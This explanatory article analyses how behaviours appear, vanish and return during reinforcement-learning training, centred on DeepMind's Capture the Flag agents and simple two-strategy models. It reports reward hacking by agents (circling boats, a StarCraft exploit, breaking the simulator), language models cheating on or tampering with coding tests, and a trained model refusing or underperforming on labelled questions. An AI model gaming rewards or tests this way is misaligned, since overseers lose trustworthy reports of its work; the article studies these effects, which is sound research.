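# How Behaviours Emerge, Disappear and Return During Reinforcement-Learning Training

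## What does it mean for a behaviour to emerge or disappear during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. The program's behaviour can change many times over a long training run. An agent in a video game may stand still early in training and later start exploring. A language model may start to cheat on coding tests, stop, and then start again. Researchers say that a behaviour emerged or disappeared, but these terms are imprecise unless they specify what they counted and when.

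### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the two possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, although nobody wrote that rule into it.

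The change happens in small steps. After each attempt the training algorithm adds up the rewards that followed an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this sum the return, and usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor so that early ones count for more. The algorithm then compares the return with a baseline, roughly what the policy tends to get from that state anyway. The difference is the advantage. A common form of the update is

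change in θ = step size × advantage × gradient of log π(action | state),

where π is the policy and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Take an invented case in which the room is at 65°F, a single parameter controls the choice, and the policy turns the heater on with probability 0.5. It happens to turn the heater on and gets a return of 8 where it usually gets 5, an advantage of 3. The gradient here is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter rises by 0.15 and the probability of "on" goes from 0.5 to about 0.54. Had the return been 2, the probability would have dropped to about 0.46. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the general rule in the same way: the update raises the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowers that of actions that lead to low ones. A habit is what thousands of these nudges add up to. In a neural network, moreover,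 all states share the same parameters, so a nudge meant for one situation also shifts the probabilities in others.

Most tasks have more than one thing to reward. The designer then adds up events, each multiplied by a reward weight that sets how much it counts. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a foraging game in which an agent has to look after its health, food, drink and energy. The reward at each step is

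0.1 × (1 + health term + food term + drink term + energy term),

where each term is +1 if that quantity is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with everything in good order gets 0.5 per step, and it loses 0.2 for each quantity that runs low. All four have the same weight here. If the designers doubled the weight on drink, staying close to a lake would pay better relative to hunting for food, and the same training procedure might well produce a different forager. (In DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiment the weights themselves changed while the agents were training.)

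A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one answer. Training alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the policy, and each update overwrites the previous policy. Engineers therefore save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, because without them nobody could later check how the agent behaved at, for example, the halfway point.

In competitive games the agent often trains by self-play, against current or past copies of itself. The task gets harder as the agent improves, so a strategy that beat earlier opponents may lose to later ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an account by David Silver of DeepMind about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. In a single 40-day run of self-play, the program discovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over a very long time, then discarded some of them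 in favour of its own, although the object of the game stayed the same.

### Reward hacking

The reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants and may not match it. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the scoring to obtain high reward without doing the intended task. The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where researchers used the in-game score as the reward. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, because kills earned points and progress towards the end of the game was hard.

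*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition, under which a stand-in reward is "unhackable" relative to the true one if raising the expected return on the stand-in can never lower the expected return on the true reward. This condition is demanding, and poorly chosen reward weights can be enough to violate it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a classification by Pan and colleagues that lists three kinds of reward error, including "misweighting", in which the designer rewards sensible things but gets their relative importance wrong.

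The update rule treats a reward hack and an intended strategy the same way, as actions followed by a return. A hack can therefore emerge, fade and come back through the same process as a good opening in Go.

### Language models

Lambert explains that for language models, the state is a prompt and the action is the whole answer, so a rollout is one prompt plus one answer. Training starts with a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. The reward comes either from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. A popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting this average from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's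 standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem and two pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the two that passed and less likely to write answers like the six that failed. If one of the two passed by cheating, training reinforces the cheating too. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

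### The behaviour rate

To follow a behaviour through training, one defines it, takes a checkpoint, lets that policy make many attempts and counts. The behaviour rate at checkpoint t is

p(t) = rollouts that contain the behaviour ÷ all rollouts sampled at t.

In a long game, it may make more sense to count short segments of play than whole games. A behaviour can also be defined very narrowly. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) treats it as one action in one state, such as slowing down when close behind another car in a driving game, and tracks the probability of that action from one training round to the next. The behaviour's rate is then just the policy's probability of taking that action. "Cheats on the test" or "defends the base" covers too many sequences of actions for this, so researchers have to collect rollouts and count how often the behaviour occurs.

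Emergence, decline and revival can then be defined by when p(t) crosses two thresholds, which are best fixed in advance, say at 30% and 10%. A behaviour emerges when its rate, having started low, first reaches 30%, and that training step is its onset. It declines if the rate later falls to 10% or below, and revives if the rate then climbs back to 30%. With only one threshold, a behaviour whose rate hovered around it would seem to disappear and return at every other checkpoint. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and the same pattern can count as a revival under one pair and a dip under another.

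Small samples can produce the same pattern by chance. *WATERFALL* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, shows three episodes from each of six checkpoints of one agent, between 500,000 and 5 million steps. The number of successful episodes at each checkpoint is 0, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 3, in order. Treated as success rates, these counts would show the behaviour emerging, partly declining and recovering, but the decline may be chance. An agent that succeeds two times in three will get one success or none in about a quarter of three-episode samples.

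### What a falling rate can mean

Suppose the rate of a behaviour, measured over many samples, falls from 60% to zero. We can't tell from the rate alone what happened to the model.

A model that stops showing a behaviour may have lost the ability to produce it. In that case, later updates made for other reasons have changed the parameters the behaviour depended on. Neither a direct request nor a situation designed to elicit the behaviour would bring it out, and the model would have to learn it again through training.

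A policy may also be able to perform a behaviour but seldom do so. For example, a forager that used to wait for food near its starting point can still wait, but the policy has moved most of its probability to roaming because roaming earns more reward. The probability that remains on waiting is the residual probability. If it is one in a thousand, a sample of 200 rollouts will contain no waiting about four times in five, and the measured rate will be zero even though the policy can still produce the behaviour.

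Or the behaviour may be as common as ever in situations that the sample left out. The behaviour rate is an average over situations,

p(t) = Σ d(s) × q(s, t),

where d(s) is the share of sampled rollouts in which situation s arises and q(s, t) is how often the policy shows the behaviour there. A model may tamper with tests only when it can see the test file. Take the visible test files out of the sampled tasks and p(t) falls to zero without any change in the model. In games this can happen with nobody touching the tasks, since the agent's own choices determine which situations it reaches. One that no longer gets as far as the enemy base has no occasion to show what it would do there.

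Telling these apart takes further experiments, such as asking for the behaviour outright, rewarding it again and timing its return, or sampling from a wider range of tasks. A published figure for "erosion" is seldom enough to do this. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a behaviour into a language model and then trained the model further on harmless data. The behaviour weakened. At the low learning rates they used, it weakened more when they continued training the same small set of add-on weights than when they started a fresh set or updated the whole model. They trained on example answers rather than by reward, so the result applies only loosely to reinforcement learning. Still, if the size of the drop depends on which weights are updated, it is a poor guide to how much of the ability is left.

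### The same behaviour, or a new one with the same purpose

A rise after a decline poses a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II battles in which the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One kind of unit regrows its shields, so the agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and shoot them down again repeatedly. After the designers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

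Whether the behaviour returned here depends on how it is defined. Under "lets shields recover in order to hit them again", it emerged, declined and did not return. Under "exploits a flaw in the game or its scoring", it declined and revived, or perhaps never went away. Both definitions are legitimate, though only the narrow one describes a single strategy. If an old strategy returns, its residual probability may fully explain why, because training still had something to reinforce. But the agent must stumble on a new variant before training can reinforce it, and the record of the old exploit gives little idea of when that will happen. A claim of revival should therefore apply the same definition to the first rise and the second.

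### What the reward curve leaves out

People usually picture a training run as a reward curve, which plots average reward against training time, but the curve may reveal little about the agent's behaviour. For example, an imaginary foraging agent can get food by waiting near its starting point or by roaming. At any checkpoint, both strategies earn the same number of points, and that number grows as the agent becomes more skilled. Rollouts that use neither strategy earn nothing.

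| Checkpoint | Rate of waiting | Rate of roaming | Points when using either | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 25 | 24 |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | 30 | 30 |

The average reward climbs by five or six points at every checkpoint. Meanwhile, waiting emerges, gives way to roaming and then returns. The reward curve shows none of these changes because both strategies earn the same reward. The example was built that way. Real strategies rarely earn exactly the same reward, and an abrupt switch between them will often appear as a kink or a plateau. But if their rewards are similar, the switch will be lost in the noise.

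Something close to this happened in the foraging game. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that their agents began with a "fishing" strategy, staying near the starting point for long periods. Around 20,000 iterations into training, the agents abruptly began to travel farther, make tools much more often and trade off food against water more cleverly. The researchers saw this by tracking several separate measures, and report that such transitions were only partly visible in the reward curves.

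The curve can also rise while what it is meant to measure gets worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook based on language-model runs on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One remedy is to look at the rollouts. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, includes a replay tool that shows the model's observations, written reasoning, actions and rewards together. Researchers can use it to check whether an agent has learned a more direct route or keeps repeating a move that leaves it stuck.

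## What did the Capture the Flag experiment find?

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) contains the clearest record of behaviours coming and going over a training run. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, trained agents to play a team video game from the screen image and tracked what the agents did throughout training. One behaviour became common and then almost vanished, while another returned late in training. The reward weights changed over the same period, but there is only fairly thin evidence that they drove the behaviour.

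### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Each of the two teams has a base with a flag. To score a capture, a player picks up the opponents' flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag. Anyone on the carrier's team can then pick it up, and anyone on the other team can return it by touching it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Defence also helps a team score, because it cannot complete a capture while its own flag is missing.

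The agents played two against two on randomly generated maps, so memorising a map did not help. Each agent acted 15 times a second, each time receiving an 84 by 84 pixel image and choosing one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates had no communication channel, and each learned separately. Training lasted about 450,000 games, or two billion actions per agent, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play.

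After training, the agents won more often than strong humans did in a tournament with 40 human players. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents and still won only a quarter of their games on random maps.

### Thirteen reward weights

Jaderberg and colleagues tried the obvious reward for such a game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the agents learned nothing. A game consists of 4,500 actions, and a single number at the end gives little information about which of them helped. Rewards were also discounted by a factor of 0.99 per action, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about a fifth of its value, and at the start of a game the result counted for practically nothing.

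The agents therefore needed rewards along the way. Quake registers 13 kinds of event and has a default points scheme for them:

| Event | Good or bad for the agent | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | good | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | good | 1 |
| Agent returns its own flag | good | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | good | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | good | 0 |
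| Teammate returns the flag | good | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent with the flag | good | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | good | 1 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | bad | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | bad | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | bad | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | bad | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | bad | 0 |

In an invented game, an agent picks up the flag three times, captures it twice, tags five opponents who aren't carrying a flag and concedes two captures. Ignoring discounting, Quake's points give it 3 × 1 + 2 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 20, with no deduction for the conceded captures. A penalty of 3 for each of them would reduce the total to 14. If the agent could have prevented both captures by staying at home, but made two fewer tags as a result, it would have scored 18 under either scheme, so in this example defending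 raises the total only if there is a penalty.

DeepMind's main agent, For The Win (FTW), used a table of 13 weights instead of Quake's points. Each FTW agent had its own table, which the researchers call its internal reward. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, positive for good events and negative for bad ones, and the training procedure then adjusted them.

### Population-based training

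Population-based training did this. It trains many agents at once and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) had introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to tune settings such as the learning rate. They stressed that it finds a schedule of settings that changes during training, whereas older methods look for one fixed set. In Capture the Flag, these settings included the reward weights.

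The population had 30 agents. For each training game, the system picked one agent at random and filled the other three places with agents of similar skill. It used the results to calculate an Elo rating for every agent, as is done for chess players. Every so often, it used the ratings of two agents to estimate how likely two copies of one were to beat two copies of the other. If the gap in ratings was big enough, the system replaced the weaker agent's policy, 13 reward weights and other settings with those of the stronger agent.

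It is not quite clear how much stronger one agent had to be than another before copying took place. Jaderberg and colleagues write that it happened when an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70 percent. Taken literally, this would include two equally good agents. They may have meant that the stronger agent needed at least a 70 percent chance, which under their formula corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points. The smaller the required lead, the faster a successful agent's descendants can take over the population.

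Once copied, each value had a 5 percent chance of mutating, which raised or lowered it by 20 percent. One setting of the network's internal clock followed a different rule. The agent's settings then could not mutate again during a burn-in period of 1,000 games, so that its policy had time to adapt to them.

These changes are small. If the 5 percent chance applies to each weight independently, about half of all copies inherit all 13 weights unchanged. Doubling a weight by mutation takes four upward steps (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), although an agent can also get a much larger weight at once by copying an agent that started with one. A 20 percent change cannot turn a penalty into a reward, so the signs stayed as the researchers had set them.

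Training therefore worked on two levels. Reinforcement learning changed each agent's policy to collect more internal reward, and copying and mutation changed the internal reward to win more games. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that the greedy selection on the second level can lower performance later in training. It gives the learning rate as an example. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for a long time before lowering it, and population-based training produces weaker networks than such schedules do. Jaderberg and his co-authors list greediness among the limitations of their own experiment. A reward weight that spread through the population belonged to agents that were winning at the time, so it was not necessarily the best weight for playing Capture the Flag.

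### Sorting play into 32 behaviours

The researchers let an algorithm sort the play into types and then examined those types, rather than defining "attack" and "defence" beforehand and counting them.

The researchers recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed, with two copies of the agent playing two copies of Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium strength. They cut the games into two-second segments of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features taken from the game engine. The features included which kind of room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate, how far away the flags were and who was holding them. Each segment was therefore a grid of 30 × 56 = 1,680 ones and zeros.

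Such grids are hard to compare directly, because two segments of the same manoeuvre can differ in hundreds of cells if one starts half a second later. So the researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers (128 in this case) and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. To make accurate rebuilding possible, the list has to keep the segment's main features and drop the incidental ones. The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the lists for 400,000 segments. This model treats the data as a set of overlapping clusters, whose number they set to 32, and assigns each segment to the cluster it most probably came from.

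Many of the clusters matched recognisable behaviours, including camping in the opponents' base, following a teammate, defending the home base, waiting to reappear after a tag and crossing empty rooms. The behaviour rate of a cluster is the share of segments that fall into it.

Two aspects of this method make the record more trustworthy than most. The researchers pooled the recordings from different agents before they trained the autoencoder, so a behaviour such as "defence" has the same definition throughout training. The opponent in the recorded games was also always Bot 3, so a change in a behaviour's rate can't have come from a change of opponent. But the choice of features limits what the method can find. The features include the distance to the teammate and the type of room, which makes following and base defence easy to detect. A habit such as taking a detour to avoid the enemy's usual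 route would be harder to detect.

### What came and went

Jaderberg and colleagues plot three of the 32 behaviours over the 450,000 games. Early in training, agents began camping in the opponents' base, waiting next to the spot where the flag would reappear after a capture so they could take it again at once. Following a teammate who carries the flag became very prominent around the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

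Teammate following clearly emerged and then declined. It is less certain that defence revived, since a revival requires that it first became common and then dropped. The researchers write in their graph's caption that defence "resurges", but in the main text they write only that it is most prominent later in training. They show curves but set no thresholds, so readers can't judge the depth of the dip against a fixed standard.

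None of this was visible in the agents' results. In DeepMind's graph, the agent's Elo rating climbs steadily, passing the average human after about 100,000 games and the strong humans after about 180,000. The agent's play most closely resembled human play after 200,000 games, judging by how often each of the 32 behaviours occurred. After that, the agent kept getting stronger but played less like a human.

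The same figure shows three of the 13 reward weights. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training. Later it shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

These magnitudes are relative, so one weight can appear to grow only because another has shrunk. If an agent's only weights were 6 for picking up the flag, 2 for tagging and 2 for conceding, their shares of the total would be 60, 20 and 20 percent. If the weight on picking up then fell to 1 and the others stayed the same, the shares would become 20, 40 and 40 percent. The penalty for conceding would have doubled relative to the total, although the agent would lose exactly as much per conceded capture as before. A doubled penalty may therefore mean only that picking up flags had become less valuable. Relative size still determines the agent's choice between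 attack and defence, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of strategies.

### Did the weights cause the changes?

The researchers connect a behaviour with a weight only once, when they describe the return of home defence as "in line with" the increased penalty for conceding captures. A causal link is plausible because a bigger penalty makes preventing captures more valuable, but they claim only that the two changes occurred together. They propose no link between the weights and camping or following.

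The agents' opponents also became far better during training, because the agents trained against each other. An agent that leaves its base open loses the penalty per capture multiplied by the number of captures a defender would have prevented. This loss doubles if opponents learn to score twice as often, just as it does if the penalty doubles. A policy could return to defence for either reason. The use of Bot 3 in the recorded games establishes that the policy had changed, but not what in training had changed it.

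The copying rule adds another difficulty, because a losing agent takes over both the winner's policy and the winner's weights. Suppose one agent has become good at defending for some unrelated reason and happens to have a high penalty for conceding. If it wins and others copy it, both the defending and the high penalty become common, although the penalty did nothing. Biologists call this hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Copying can also make a behaviour more common without any agent learning it by trial and error. If 10 agents out of 30 defend and their copies replace the other 20, the average rate of defence across the population triples.

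The learning rate and several other training settings also evolved, and the agents' understanding of the game changed during training. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal state and found that it contained information about the flags before it contained information about tagging or the teammate's situation. An agent can't learn to follow the flag carrier until its network represents that its teammate has the flag. This may partly explain why following came later than camping, regardless of the reward weights.

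A match between two curves may also be weak evidence that they are related. The 13 weights and 32 behaviours give 416 pairs to compare, and curves that drift slowly over one training run will often move together by chance. The researchers do not report whether the same sequence occurred in a second run.

### A different explanation for the loss of following

The work appeared in *Science* in May 2019, and DeepMind published an article about it on its website. In that article, *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that following declined because the agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. They do not mention any reward weight in this explanation.

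This might work because two agents that move together cover only one part of the map. If one carries the flag home while the other waits in the opponents' base, the second can pick up the next flag as soon as the first has scored. Jaderberg similarly told the *New York Times* that an agent can camp in the opponents' base only if it is relying on its teammates, and Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends* reprints the remark.

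Some evidence for better teamwork comes from a test called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of an agent bring home as many flags as they can. The full FTW agents averaged 37 flags per match, while a version without the temporal hierarchy, a second part of the network that updates only every 5 to 20 steps, averaged 23. The researchers observed that the full agents had learned a way of coordinating in the maze that the simpler versions had not. The test used fully trained agents, so it doesn't show when the coordination developed or whether it replaced the habit of following a teammate.

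The order of events doesn't quite fit this explanation, because camping, the best example of complementary play, appeared early, before following peaked. Perhaps early camping had little to do with teamwork. Picking up the flag carried a large weight at that stage, and an agent that waits beside the flag earns a reward each time it picks it up, whether or not it brings it home. That is a guess, though, and it is easy to find a weight that fits a behaviour after the fact. One could likewise explain following by the reward for a teammate's captures, which is among the ten weights that the figure leaves out.

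By the time of the *Science* publication, the team had trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, about the reaction time of a human player. Strong humans still won only 21 percent of their games against these agents. The team had also moved on to full Quake maps and other game modes. Training still lasted around 450,000 games, the figure given in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI has used teamwork to beat humans at a first-person shooter*. The delayed agents would have been a good second test of whether following fades, but in the article DeepMind gives only their win rates and statistics such as how often they captured flags and tagged opponents.

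### The runs with fixed weights

DeepMind trained two comparison agents with fixed reward weights, using Quake's default points throughout training. One trained by self-play, and the other trained in a population with the same copying of policies and settings as the FTW agents. The population version is the more useful comparison, because the FTW agent without the temporal hierarchy had an identical setup except that its reward weights evolved. In the fetch test, the agents with fixed points averaged 14 flags and those with evolved weights averaged 23, so the evolved weights evidently affected how well the agents played.

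To tell whether the evolved rewards also made following disappear and defence return, we would need behaviour rates over the course of training for both versions. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report these for the runs with fixed points. They give a behaviour profile for the self-play agent, but do not show how it changed during training. That history would be useful because Quake's points include no penalty for conceding a capture. If defence had also returned late in that population, a rising penalty could hardly be necessary for its return.

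The researchers found camping in the opponents' base only in agents with the temporal hierarchy. Agents without it also had evolving weights but never developed the habit, so evolving weights were not enough to produce camping in this experiment, and the design of the network mattered.

Experiments with simulated football come somewhat closer to isolating the reward. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) compared players trained with a standard reward scheme to players trained with extra rewards meant to encourage coordinated play. Both sets got up, ran and controlled the ball about equally well. But with the extra rewards, the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 percent lower, which suggests that the players kicked towards it less. Changing the reward thus altered one behaviour and left others about the same. However, the experiment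 compared reward schemes and didn't track the effect of changing a weight within a run. Population-based training also seemed to tune the larger number of reward weights poorly, perhaps because the population had only 16 players.

Football experiments also give a reason not to expect the same sequence of behaviours everywhere. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a population of agents went from random movement to chasing the ball and then to coordinated play. Their reward for scoring and penalty for conceding evolved separately. The agents in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) trained first alone, then one against one, then two against two. In the last stage, one measure of teamwork dropped sharply and then rose for the rest of training, whereas in an earlier study it had risen at first and then fallen. A different training method can evidently reverse the direction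 in which a behaviour develops.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why defence came back, one could save the whole population shortly before its return, say after 300,000 games, and continue training from that point in four different ways. In two of the branches the reward weights stay frozen. In the other two they follow the schedule recorded in the original run, so that every agent gets the same changes at the same time. The opponents are either current agents, which keep improving, or agents saved at the 300,000-game mark. Copying between agents is switched off in all four, so that no behaviour can spread by hitchhiking. The two explanations then lead to different predictions:

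| Reward weights | Opponents | Does defence return if the penalty is the cause? | Does it return if stronger opponents are the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the recorded schedule | Keep improving | yes | yes |
| Frozen | Keep improving | no | yes |
| Follow the recorded schedule | Frozen | yes | no |
| Frozen | Frozen | no | no |

If defence returned only in the first branch, both causes would be needed. If it returned in all four, neither would be needed, and something else would have to explain the return, such as skills the agents were still acquiring. If it returned in none, the most likely explanation would be copying itself. Each branch would need several repeats with different random seeds, since the result of a single run could be due to chance. A branch that starts from a saved population takes a third of the original training time.

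The teamwork explanation for the loss of following needs a different test, one that varies the partner's behaviour. Researchers could take agents from the middle of training, when following was at its peak, and keep their reward weights fixed. Half would continue training with partners that always stay close to the flag carrier, and half with partners that go to the opponents' base. If complementary teamwork made following obsolete, following should disappear sooner in the agents whose partners go to the opponents' base.

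## Why would training drop a strategy and later bring it back?

The Capture the Flag record doesn't show whether a growing penalty made the agents return to defence. But a much smaller, invented version of the game can show what such a penalty would do by itself and how long a policy would take to respond.

### The flip point

Suppose an agent has only two strategies. When it attacks, it picks up the flag 3 times in an average game and its team concedes 2 captures. When it defends, it picks up the flag once and its team concedes half a capture. Each pick-up earns 1 point and each conceded capture costs w points, so w is the reward weight on conceding. The average returns are

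attack: 3 − 2w

defence: 1 − 0.5w

They are equal when w = 4/3. Attack pays better below that value and defence pays better above it.

| Penalty w | Attack earns | Defence earns | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.67 | attack, by 1 |
| 4/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | neither |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | defence, by 1 |

If the penalty starts at 2, drops to 2/3 for a while and goes back to 2, training will favour defence, then attack, then defence again, even though the game stays the same.

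A small change in a weight can have more effect than a large one. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.4 reverses the ranking, while raising it from 2 to 20 leaves the ranking unchanged. In DeepMind's population, the relative penalty for conceding doubled. In this small game, that doubling would reverse the ranking if the penalty went from 1 to 2, but not if it went from 2 to 4.

Stronger opponents, the other possible cause in Capture the Flag, lower the flip point. If opponents score twice as often, attack concedes 4 captures and defence concedes 1, so the two strategies break even at w = 2/3. With the penalty fixed at 1, attack would then be the better strategy early in training (1 point against 0.5), and defence would be better later (0 against −1).

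### How fast the policy switches

Let p be the probability that the agent defends, and let D be the gap between the strategies, defence's return minus attack's. Here D = 1.5w − 2. A softmax policy stores one adjustable number for each strategy, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p = e^d ÷ (e^d + e^a),

where d is the logit for defence and a the logit for attack. Only the difference d − a matters.

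The policy's average return is attack's return plus pD. Plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to how much the average return would rise if that logit went up slightly. For d this comes to D p(1 − p), and for a it is the same amount with a minus sign, so the difference d − a grows at a rate of 2D p(1 − p). Each small change in the difference changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

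dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)².

Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates.

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, for different reasons. A policy that rarely defends gets little experience of what defending pays, which makes the logits move slowly. And when p is close to 0 or 1, even a sizeable change in the logits barely changes the probability. The natural gradient, a variant of the method, removes the second effect by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. It gives

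dp/dt = D p(1 − p).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. A type's share of a population grows in proportion to its current share and to how much better it does than average.

### Residual probability and the time to return

The two equations differ most when p is small. Take w = 2, so that defence is better by 1 point, and calculate how long p needs to climb to one half:

| Starting probability of defence | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
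|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 9.2 |

Under the plain gradient, the time is roughly 1 ÷ (2Dp) once p is small, so a strategy that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to come back. With a step size of 0.01, the time in the last row is half a million updates. Under the natural gradient, making the strategy ten times rarer adds only 2.3 units.

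Whether a strategy returns within hours or not at all during the run therefore depends largely on the probability the policy still gives it. Two policies that defend with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 can easily both have a measured rate of zero, but under the plain gradient the second takes ten times as long to return to defending. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that has almost stopped rewriting its tests.

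How small p becomes depends on how long the strategy was the worse one, and by how much. Under the plain gradient, 54 units of training at a penalty of w = 2/3 lower p for defence from one half to 0.01, and 54 units at w = 2 bring it back to one half. When the gap is equally large in both directions, the return takes exactly as long as the fall. Raising the penalty to 10/3 instead of 2 would triple the gap and cut the return to 18 units.

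The natural gradient has the same symmetry, which complicates the comparison in the table. It recovers faster from a given probability, but it also pushes an abandoned strategy to a much lower probability. After 54 units at w = 2/3, it would have reduced defence to about 4 in 10²⁴. In theory p would still recover in 54 units, but a real run would never produce a game of defence to learn from.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies the extra factor of p as the reason ordinary policy gradient adapts slowly when an action that was safe to ignore becomes valuable. Its example is matching pennies, in which a player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret, the player's shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight, grew roughly with the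 square root of the number of rounds under plain softmax policy gradient. It stayed nearly constant under Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. The player saw the payoff of both actions in every round, so it never had to try tails to find out that tails had become better.

Researchers can deliberately train a language model to behave much like this two-strategy policy. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, using only questions labelled A. The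 probability that the model answered as Alice rose to almost 1. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for B but had shifted to a character that refuses those questions.

Another version of the experiment used years as labels. After training on tasks from 2025, the model underperformed on tasks from 2026. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but not on tasks from 2027. The model evidently still produced some behaviour that the later training could reinforce. A much more direct test of the predicted return times would be to reward the Alice-and-Bob model for questions labelled B, starting from checkpoints with different residual probabilities of Bob.

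### What sampling adds

Both equations assume that every update reflects the exact average return of each strategy. In real training, a strategy influences the update only if it appears in the sampled rollouts. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one game of defence is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 15 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.16 percent for p = 0.0001. So it takes about 7 groups on average to sample the first game of defence when p = 0.01, and more than 600 when p = 0.0001.

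A lone success then has a large effect if the algorithm normalises rewards within the group, as GRPO does. At w = 2, suppose 15 attacks each earn −1 and one defence earns 0. The group's mean is −0.94 and its standard deviation is 0.24, so the defence gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each attack about −0.26. If eight of the 16 games had been defences, each defence would have got an advantage of only +1.

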